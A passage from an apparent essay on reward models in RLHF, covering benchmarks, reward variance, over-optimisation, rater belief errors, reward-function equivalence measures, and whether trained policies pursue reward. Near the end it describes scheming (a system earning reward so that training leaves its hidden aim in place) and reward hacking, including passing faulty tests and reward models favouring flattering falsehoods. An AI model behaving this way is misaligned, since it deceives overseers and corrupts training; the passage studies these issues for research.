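Bradley-Terry training rewards the network for predicting raters' choices, but in most of these domains the benchmark mostly checks whether the network recognises correct answers. Malik and colleagues chose this approach because human preferences are subjective. The benchmark therefore applies something close to the designers' standard, and a network that predicted its raters perfectly would score lower wherever they preferred a false answer.

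The scores predict how well a reward model picks among answers better than they predict how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The benchmark could identify poor reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy they were training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had already found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

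### Accurate models that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues explain part of this difference. Accuracy and best-of-N sampling both depend only on the order of the scores. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for best-of-N sampling. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the good answer beats the average by 0.4 under the second model and by only 0.01 under the first, so each update using the first model barely changes the policy.

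Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the answers the policy is likely to give. In the example, the variances are 0.0001 and 0.16. They prove a lower limit on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. This limit is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the limit tenfold. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, and training with a much less accurate one can be faster.

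To test this, they used an existing reward model as the "ground truth" instead of human judgment, and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several other reward models. One of these ranked every pair exactly as the ground truth did, but its scores were closer together. Its variance was 0.111, and it improved the language model much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The accuracy correlation was negative partly because they included a perfectly accurate reward model designed to be poor for training. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

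The squeezed model is less accurate than its perfect ranking suggests. Bradley-Terry training would penalise it, because shrinking a gap from 2 to 0.02 changes the predicted share of raters who prefer the higher-scored response from 88% to 50.5%. But differences in accuracy can't fully explain how quickly a policy improves. The ground truth had a variance of only 0.256, lower than the five ordinary reward models, and for the first couple of passes, training on one of those models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did, even though no model can be more accurate than the ground truth. How strongly scores push a policy is therefore separate from how accurate they are, just as the strength of a desire is separate from the truth of a belief.

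The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy, the language model being trained. A reward model may give clearly different scores to the answers one language model tends to produce, but nearly identical scores to another's. In experiments with publicly available models, the best reward model differed from one policy to the next. Training with the reward model that had the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but didn't raise the true reward the most, because the reward model was inaccurate.

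### Over-optimisation

A different problem is that a policy can get worse if it is trained too long against an imperfect reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy and gold scores rose together at first, but later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell.

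For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on factors such as the proxy's size and how much data it had. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to its starting level of 0 when d is 7.4. Whatever the constants, the formula implies that the improvement is gone once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the gold score's peak.

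An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Training harder for high scores produces more overrated answers. A reward model can have a low average error on the original comparisons and still be unreliable on the answers the policy ends up giving, because the comparisons contain few answers of that kind. A fixed reward model isn't corrected when it overrates an answer. DQN has some protection, because a move it overrates brings less reward than predicted, which lowers the estimate.

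Gao and colleagues found that bigger policies gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance.

Later work has found the same curve in methods that adjust a language model directly on the comparisons, without training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the formula fits them well when GPT-4's judgments serve as the gold standard. Since the problem persists without a separate reward model, its source is more likely to be the limited comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number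 of comparisons without finding a law for its effect, and that later researchers often took the proxy as given instead of asking how much optimisation its data could support.

### When raters are wrong about what happened

A reward model can also learn errors from its raters. In an early experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts from video. The hand sometimes stopped between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be holding the ball, and the raters approved.

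Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the raters thought they saw. They describe behaviour by its features and assume that a person assigns a value R to each feature. The true worth of the behaviour is then

G = Σ (how far the feature is present) × R(feature)

The feedback comes from a different sum:

feedback = Σ (how far the rater believes the feature is present) × R(feature)

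Suppose the features are "the hand is at the ball" and "the hand is holding the ball". The rater doesn't care about the hand's position but values a grasp at 10. She sees the misleading video, believes both features are present and rates it 10. An ordinary reward model learns that this behaviour is worth 10, although it is actually worth 0.

If the developers know what she believed, they can infer that the two features together are worth 10 to her, but not how much each is worth. She gives a 0 to a video in which the hand is plainly beside the ball but not holding it, so being at the ball is worth nothing and holding it is worth 10. Training can now reward real grasps and ignore the pose in front of the camera. Lang and Forré prove that this method can recover the true worth of all behaviour if the raters' beliefs about the videos, in combination, cover every mixture of features that can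 occur.

It is hard to find out what raters believe, especially when an AI system does things they can't follow. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they suggest only tentatively that the internal features of large AI models could stand in for a rater's concepts. But their equations place the error precisely in the rater's belief about what happened, not in what she wants. Her feedback combines the two in a single number, so a reward model that predicts this number perfectly has learned her false belief along with her preference.

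### Means treated as ends

A reward model can learn the wrong rewards even when raters see exactly what happened, because people often choose things for what they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm this can do in an example with three situations: a neutral one with a reward of 0, a necessary but unpleasant step with a reward of −1, and the goal, with a large reward M.

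Suppose a woman loves concerts and hates queuing. On any ordinary day there is a 1% chance that a concert comes up. She can then spend a day queuing for tickets, for a reward of −1, and go to the concert the next day, for a reward of 100. Then ordinary life resumes. A full cycle takes 102 days on average and brings a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 a day, which is the best she can do. The worst she can do is join the queue and stay in it, which brings −1 a day.

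Suppose an assistant arranges her days using a learned reward that is correct except that it gives queuing a score of 5. Going to concerts brings a learned reward of 105 every 102 days, or 1.03 a day, while staying in the queue brings 5 a day. The assistant therefore keeps her in the queue for ever, which is the worst possible result. Even a score of 1 for queuing, a hundredth of the score for a concert, would have led to the same result.

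Her own choices could easily teach the assistant this mistake. If she compares a clip of a day that ends in the queue with a clip of a day that ends with nothing on, she picks the queue because a concert follows. Reward learning usually applies the Bradley-Terry formula as if she were judging only what each clip contains. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose by what they expect to follow, and the comparisons are between single steps that together connect all the situations, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Here, the learned reward would be 97.1 higher for queuing than for an ordinary day, and 99.0 higher for the concert than for an ordinary day.

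Those figures are accurate as estimates of value. A system like DQN could use them to choose its next step and would behave well, because a value estimate already includes future rewards. Using them as rewards and adding them up is a mistake, because it counts the same concert again for every day spent in the queue. Her choices fit the learned scores perfectly, so testing the scores on more comparisons of this sort would not reveal the problem.

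Marklund and colleagues cite an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The agent, trained on a reward learned from people, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts of good therapy. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a useful early step, but the system might repeat it indefinitely because a cured patient would stop coming.

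The theorem about severe harm covers only the three-situation example. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. The danger is greatest where the goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat. It is smaller for a single factual answer, which a rater judges whole, than for a long conversation or a task with many stages.

### What the scores respond to

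Test comparisons can contain the same mistakes as the training data, so researchers also examine reward models in other ways. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-token reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text a language model processes, and there were about 128,000 or 256,000 possible replies, depending on the model.

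The models disagreed widely, although all but one ranked in the top twenty on the original RewardBench. Most also scored common words higher than rare ones, though a word's frequency has no obvious connection with what raters want. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from a website where people choose between pairs of items from Wikipedia. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between people and models, and 0.55 between pairs of models. The website's users ranked "Black people" around 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may have taught the models to give low scores to any mention of certain groups. The website's users aren't a representative sample, and one-word replies are unusual, but a test made of ordinary answers would be unlikely to reveal this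 pattern.

Some of the disagreement comes from the language models developers start with. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models from two base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, using the same comparisons and settings. The models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training but then persisted. With roughly 100,000 or more from another source, it mostly disappeared, though models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

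When two reward models trained on the same human comparisons score responses differently, the comparisons can't explain the difference. Where the comparisons give little guidance, the score seems to depend on what the base model learned from predicting text. This complicates the idea that training history determines what a reward model represents, because that history includes a long period before any rater was involved.

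Another approach is to change one property of an answer and see how the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a version by Reber and colleagues in which a language model rewrites an answer to alter, say, its tone. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so they rewrite the answer a second time to correct for them. Such tests measure effects on the score only for properties that someone has thought to vary. The same paper describes newer methods in which language models suggest possible biases and then check them.

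Other researchers look for these properties inside the network. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared how active each of 16,384 features was in chosen and rejected answers from safety data. GPT-4o labelled the top-ranked feature as responding to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. But by their formula, that feature was more active in the chosen answers. It may also respond to refusals that describe the harm, in which case the label is incomplete. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds the reward model on such features, so each score can be traced to a few of them. In Malik and colleagues' results, a model of this type scored 73.8, about ten points below the leader.

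Dividing a reward model's score among its components doesn't show which of them caused it. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) notes that a reward model's last step computes w·h + b, where h is the network's final list of activations. Since h is a sum of contributions from every layer, the score can be divided exactly among 64 components. Nadaf then replaced each component's activations for the better answer with those for the worse one and measured the change in the score. For one pair of answers, a component in the last layer contributed most, at 5.60, but replacing it and its neighbours had almost no effect. Replacing one in the first layer changed the score by 30.31, which is not very surprising, because everything later in the network depends on that layer. Nadaf tested only one pair of answers in each of three categories, so the averages mean little, but the example is enough to show that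 a component can contribute a lot to the score even when replacing it barely changes the score.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also differed in how they treated length. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, trained to avoid this, had overcorrected and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

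Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference as a direction p of length 1, and subtracted it:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α at 1, this removes the activations' entire component along p. Afterwards, models still scored the direct version higher where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but now scored the hedged version higher where they had ranked them wrongly. The original scores therefore seem to have contained both a general bias toward directness and some information about whether the answer was right, which the bias had hidden. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

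Explicit confidence ratings were harder to separate from correctness. In one model, removing the directions for low, medium and high confidence raised the correlation between the rating it scored highest and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In the model that led the benchmark, removing them cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, so those directions must have carried useful information as well as bias.

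Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. No simple subtraction fixed this, because removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. A network could learn to treat agreement as evidence that an answer is correct, since it sometimes is, and a high score for a flattering falsehood would then be a mistaken estimate. But the network could also have learned that raters like being agreed with, in which case the same score might accurately predict how they would rate the answer.

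## When two reward functions count as the same

The numerical distance between a learned reward function and the true one does not determine whether they lead to the same behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a large constant takes it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a reward function with tiny values everywhere is numerically close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order. We therefore have to say which differences matter before calling a learned reward accurate.

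### Different numbers, same best policy

In a simplified version of the concert example, the woman can stay at home or join the queue. From the queue, she can keep waiting or go in to the concert, and after the concert she goes home. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Move | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | −1 |
| Join the queue | −1 | 7 |
| Keep waiting | −1 | −3 |
| Go in to the concert | 10 | −10 |
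| Go home afterwards | 0 | 9 |

Every number has changed, and going into the concert now has the lowest reward instead of the highest. But starting from home, she has only three fixed ways to behave.

| Policy | Return from true reward | Return from altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay at home | 0 | −10 |
| Join the queue and wait for ever | −10 | −20 |
| Keep going to concerts | 29.5 | 19.5 |

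Each return is 10 lower, so concerts are still the best policy by the same margin.

The alteration is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a safe way to give a learning system extra guidance. One assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

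γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potentials are 10 for home, 20 for the queue and 0 for the concert. The reward for joining the queue therefore rises by 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and the reward for going in to the concert falls by 20. Along any endless path, the discounted additions cancel except for the potential of the starting point, which is subtracted, so every return fell by 10.

Ng and colleagues proved that neither potential shaping nor multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes which policies are best. Any other change can make a worse policy look best in some environment. The bonus that kept the woman in the queue for ever in the earlier version of the example was such a change.

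*Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, shows that shaping lowers each situation's value by that situation's potential but leaves every action's advantage unchanged. If the potential is the optimal value function, the new optimal values are all zero. Information about the future can therefore be in either the reward or the value function, and a critic that is accurate for one of two equivalent rewards will be wrong for the other.

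### What choices reveal

If the woman in the example always goes to concerts, we learn that they are worth the queue to her. Any reward above about 1.1 for going in would produce the same behaviour, so watching her can't show whether the reward is 2 or 2,000, however long we watch. Researchers call such a reward partially identifiable. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains unknown about a reward even with unlimited data of various kinds, leaving aside moves that never happen.

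| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The actions of a perfect agent | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The actions of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often | Shaping, and how a reward is divided among an action's possible results |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least the unit of reward, and in some environments almost everything except the order of the rewards |
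| Comparisons of the same clips with Bradley-Terry errors | Nothing |
| Choices between gambles over whole histories | The unit of reward, and shaping |

People's errors help show how much more they like one option than another. If someone picks a concert over a film 88% of the time, we can infer a reward gap of 2, but if she always picks the concert, we learn only that she likes it more. This inference works only if people err in the way the formula assumes and we know how error-prone they are, because doubling all the rewards and halving a person's sensitivity to them gives the same choices. *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a thesis, warns that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complex for a simple model to capture fully.

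What can be learned from a comparison also depends on which clips are compared. If two clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, so the comparison can't reveal the constant. But in a task that can end, adding +1 per step rewards the system for prolonging the task. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), adding 50 artificial comparisons designed to fix this problem led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

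Some methods choose by convention among reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalisation rule to pick one. Because the rule is a convention, there is no fact about whether it picked the accurate one.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is used for. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes considering every reward that fits the data and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the data show only that going in to the concert is worth between 2 and 20. An assistant planning the woman's days can still choose the best policy, since that policy is concerts throughout the range. If it must instead estimate how much a concert is worth to her, its safest answer is 11,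 which could be wrong by 9.

### Measuring the distance

Training a policy on a learned reward and watching what it does can miss errors in the reward, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. The policy will choose A in every test where A is available, so those tests won't reveal the error. If A later becomes unavailable, the policy will choose C, the user's least preferred option.

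Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the reward functions directly. It first removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average and the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for situations and actions drawn at random. If shaping has lowered every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it has lowered the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The other terms do the same for s′ and for constants.

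EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of moves. Correlation does not depend on units, so this step also normalises the rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which is the return, measured by the true reward, that is lost by following the best policy for the learned reward:

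regret ≤ 16K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the sampled moves cover those that the two best policies would make, and its best possible value is 1. The limit is loose, since with γ at 0.99 and K at 1, a distance of 0.01 still allows a regret of 16 times the reward's typical size. But it holds even in environments where actions have different effects, provided that the sample covers what happens there.

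The limit is useless when coverage is poor, as Gleave and colleagues showed with a reward they called Mirage. It matched the true reward in a maze except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. When they sampled moves from an agent wandering at random, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a reward learned from comparisons (0.069). Yet policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, against −5.6 for the reward learned from comparisons and −5.2 for the true reward. Adding an expert's moves to the sample, so that it covered more of the maze, raised Mirage's distance to 0.397.

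EPIC's averages also include moves that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is often inaccurate on such moves because they weren't in its training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this line of work to cases where researchers have sampled only a few of the possible moves.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), the family of measures that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes account of how the environment works. Besides shaping and units, it ignores how a reward is divided among an action's possible results, since only the average affects which policy is best. One way to remove the first and last of these differences is to replace each reward with the average of

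R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)

over the results S′ that the action can have, where V is the value function of any fixed policy.

In the concert example, we can use the policy of staying put at home or in the queue. With the true reward, its values are 0 at home, −10 in the queue and 0 at the concert. The standardised reward for joining the queue is −1 − 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, for going in it is 10 + 10 + 0 = 20, and the rest are 0. With the altered reward, the policy's values are −10, −30 and 0. The standardised reward for joining the queue is then 7 + 10 − 27 = −10, and for going in it is −10 + 30 + 0 = 20, so the two standardised rewards are identical.

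The next step is to divide by the overall size, here √(10² + 20²) = 22.4, which removes the unit. The last step is to measure the straight-line distance between the results, which can be at most 2. If an assistant scored each day in the queue at −0.9 instead of −1, its reward would be 0.02 from the true one. If it scored each day at 10, the distance would be 1.97, and staying in the queue for ever would maximise its learned reward.

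Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. In a given environment, the worst possible regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. EPIC gives no such lower bound on regret. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one version of STARC correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

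The proofs cover only environments with finitely many situations and actions, and in larger ones the distance has to be estimated by sampling. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 because of sampling noise, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the reversed reward was higher, at 1.71, so the method still ranked the rewards sensibly.

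### Low error, high regret

Mirage is an instance of a general problem. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that a sufficiently low average error on the training distribution ensures low regret once a policy is optimised, but how low the error must be depends on the data. For any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret.

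Suppose 999 in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers deserve a score of 0.5, and a reward model scores them correctly. The remaining one deserves 0 but gets 1. The average error is only 0.001, yet a policy that maximises the model's score will always give the bad kind of answer, which deserves 0, when it could have given answers that deserve 0.5. As with over-optimisation, the policy gives answers that are rare in the data.

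If the rarest kind of answer makes up a share p of the data and the average error is ε, the error on any one kind is at most ε/p. When p is 0.001, the average error must be at most 0.00005 to guarantee that every error is within 0.05 and the loss within 0.1. In a system with millions of possible answers, p is so small that this guarantee is practically useless.

Fluri and colleagues found that penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point doesn't remove the problem. With the Kullback-Leibler penalty described earlier and λ at 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e^(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, and so gives that answer about 96% of the time. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts this to about 0.3%, but a penalty that strong also limits what the policy can gain from correct scores.

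Newer work tries to measure or correct the reward model's error on the outputs the policy comes to produce. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) judges a reward model by the true reward earned by the policy optimised against it, instead of by the model's average error. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to give. In the example, the bad answer would count about 960 times as much as before. The method improved results in summarisation and chatbot training, but reweighting can't help with kinds of answer that are missing from the data.

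### Accurate for what?

On these measures, a reward function is accurate to the extent that maximising it would lead to the right behaviour. Apart from shaping and units, it can be right or wrong only in how it ranks policies. Its correctness conditions therefore involve its motivational role, whereas a belief about Saturday's weather is true or false whatever anyone does about it.

This is weaker than saying that an accurate reward motivates anything. The distance between two reward functions is the same whether or not anyone trains a system on either. A psychologist could write down a client's reward function correctly without being inclined to act on it, just as Anscombe's detective can copy the shopper's list without wanting anything on it. The correctness conditions refer to what a system would do if it maximised the reward, but a pure description can still meet them.

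A reward can also be right or wrong about the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, not just their order. Suppose a concert is worth 10, a film 4 and an evening in 0. An even chance of a concert or an evening in is worth 5, so it beats the film. If the film were worth 6, the order of the three would be the same, but the film would beat the gamble. This fits the behavioural account, because the relative gaps affect choices between gambles. EPIC and STARC both take them into account.

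Both measures ignore units, so they treat a reward function and the same function with every score halved as identical. But in training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling λ, and in the chatbot example it cuts the share of bad answers from 96% to 13%. So rewards that are equivalent for an unrestricted maximiser aren't equivalent for the training method chatbot developers commonly use.

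A learned reward that is accurate in one environment can also become badly wrong in another, even though the reward itself hasn't changed. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 10. A learned reward that gives 1 for buying the ticket, win or lose, has the right average, so its STARC distance from the true reward is 0. Both rewards favour a sure 2 over the ticket. If the chance of winning rises to one in two, the ticket is worth 5, but the learned reward still gives 1, so the system still chooses the sure 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data don't determine how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, the learned reward for any action whose effects have changed could be almost anything.

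Even in a fixed environment, equivalent rewards can affect a system differently while it is still learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with a limited view to cross a small grid with a line of lava. Shaping based on the shortest open path made them learn faster than the plain reward did. Shaping based on straight-line distance had no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. Halfway across, the straight-line version added about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the additions came to the same total whether or not the agent died, so dying was never the best policy. But an agent that hasn't yet learned this responds to the rewards for single steps.

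Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that some reinforcement learners make the same updates whether they receive shaping rewards based on a potential function or start with that potential added to their value estimates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against assuming that this holds for neural networks. Where it holds, one can describe the same change as either a different reward or a different initial prediction. A misleading potential is then a false prediction that experience can correct, even though the reward containing it ranks every policy correctly.

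## Goals inside networks that have no separate reward component

After training, developers can discard the reward model and the critic and keep only the policy. Nobody designed any part of the policy to be its goal, so any goal it has must lie somewhere in the network's ordinary workings.

### Whether a policy pursues reward

Since 2022, some AI safety researchers have argued that a policy shaped by reward need not have reward as its goal, because what a training process uses can differ from what the trained system pursues. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was guiding the robot at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot has never acted on a prediction about the button, so training has not strengthened any tendency to do so. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it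 may have no inclination to press it.

Under the definition used in this argument, a system pursues reward only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A high training score can't show this preference, because reward and task completion occur together in training.

Training that selects for high reward does not necessarily produce a system that seeks reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people use contraception. When something always accompanies reward, training favours seeking that thing as strongly as seeking reward. If the robot gets reward only at the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, its training favours seeking red objects just as much as seeking reward.

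The argument is weaker for systems that plan or that go on learning while in use. AlphaGo's search compares moves by how likely they are to lead to a win, which is what it was rewarded for in training. Training can also produce a network that keeps learning from reward after training ends. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if the reward moves to the right lever after training. But if a network has a record of its recent rewards and was trained while the reward kept moving, it switches levers after perhaps five failures, even though its weights are fixed.

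The second network's choices depend on reward in a way that the first network's don't. But the rule "change levers after five failures" would produce the same choices, so this task alone can't show that the network represents reward as something to obtain. A better test would make reward available in an unfamiliar way. Language models raise a further difficulty for the original argument, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Some of them may already reason about what a grader will reward, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that reasoning.

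### Several motivations that fit the same training

In the behavioural selection model (2025), these possibilities are rivals that training may fail to distinguish between. Its main idea is that a motivation gains influence over a system if it leads to behaviour that training strengthens. For example, if a coding assistant's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, at least three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum reward.

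- The assistant might aim at reward itself, or at something closely tied to it, such as keeping its influence over how the finished system behaves.
- It might aim at something beyond training, such as a distant future with more paperclips, and earn reward so that training leaves this aim in place. Researchers call such a system a schemer.
- It might have a patchwork of narrower aims, such as passing tests where there are tests and pleasing the reward model where there is one.

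An assistant that aimed only to write correct programs could earn less reward than any of these, because it would fail a faulty test that the others would find a way to pass.

Training on reward can't select between motivations that earn the same amount. Other influences might, because networks may be more likely to learn motivations that take fewer parameters to encode or less reasoning to act on, but nobody knows how strong these tendencies are. Developers can also create situations in which the motivations lead to different behaviour. For example, they might credibly offer an assistant a high reward for doing something harmful. An assistant that sought reward would accept, whereas one that sought lasting influence would refuse, because accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it.

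In this model, a motivation is only a convenient description of how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. The description could be useful even if no single state inside the assistant corresponded to "passing tests" or "reward". Finding such a state requires looking inside the network and having a way to distinguish a representation of a goal from other causes of behaviour.

### Ward's test

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes a criterion for directive representation, mainly with brains in mind. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it causes a muscle to contract, and saying that it also represents a command to contract adds nothing to the explanation. Ward calls this kind of state a trigger and contrasts it with a state in a monkey's premotor cortex that leads the monkey to grasp things. The same state can produce different finger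 movements, depending on the object and the position of the hand, but the outcome is always a grasp. Saying that the state represents grasping helps explain how the monkey succeeds in such varied conditions.

On Ward's account, a state that shapes behaviour represents an outcome only if it can help bring about that outcome through different behaviours. Its contribution must also be specific, so that fine-grained changes in the state make fine-grained changes in the outcome. Activity that keeps a person balanced helps her throw a ball, but it doesn't represent throwing, because it contributes in the same way to almost everything she does. The state need not have produced several behaviours already, as long as it would do so if conditions changed. The test suits networks well because researchers can change the conditions as often as they like.

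The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can circulate blood at 80 beats a minute or at 90, and if those are two behaviours, the heart seems to represent circulation. Ward sketches two replies. The purpose of the explanation might determine which behaviours count as different, or two behaviours might differ only if the system that uses the state treats them as different. The problem is worse for networks, because almost any change of input slightly alters the output numbers. The test is therefore useful only if we first describe outputs at a sensible level, such as routes or words.

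### The cheese marker

In 2023 Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, that tracked where the cheese was. They could often send the mouse towards a different square by raising the activation at that square, although their control was partial.

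The marker does fairly well on Ward's test. The mouse has to take different turns to reach the marked square from different starting points, and moving the mark changes the destination. The mark only partly controlled the mouse, which suggests that it is one influence among several. Eleven channels carry similar information, so the unaltered ones may also have pulled the mouse back towards the real cheese.

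However, redirecting the mouse doesn't show that the marker is a goal. Changing a woman's belief about where the coffee is would also change where she goes to get it. The marker could likewise be a belief about where the cheese is, with the tendency to approach cheese built into the rest of the network. Ward designed her test to separate directive representations from triggers, but it doesn't separate them from beliefs, because beliefs can also lead to many different behaviours.

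It would help to know whether the network uses the marker for anything besides drawing the mouse to a square. If the network also used it to avoid the cheese in some mazes, the marker would look more like a plain belief. If it has no other use, it is closer to the honeybee's dance in Millikan's example, which both describes where the nectar is and directs other bees there. An altered marker would then be false, because there is no cheese on the square, but it would still draw the mouse there.

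### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2025 Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no planning procedure built in. The network was recurrent, meaning it carried activations from one step to the next. Using probes on these activations, they could read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

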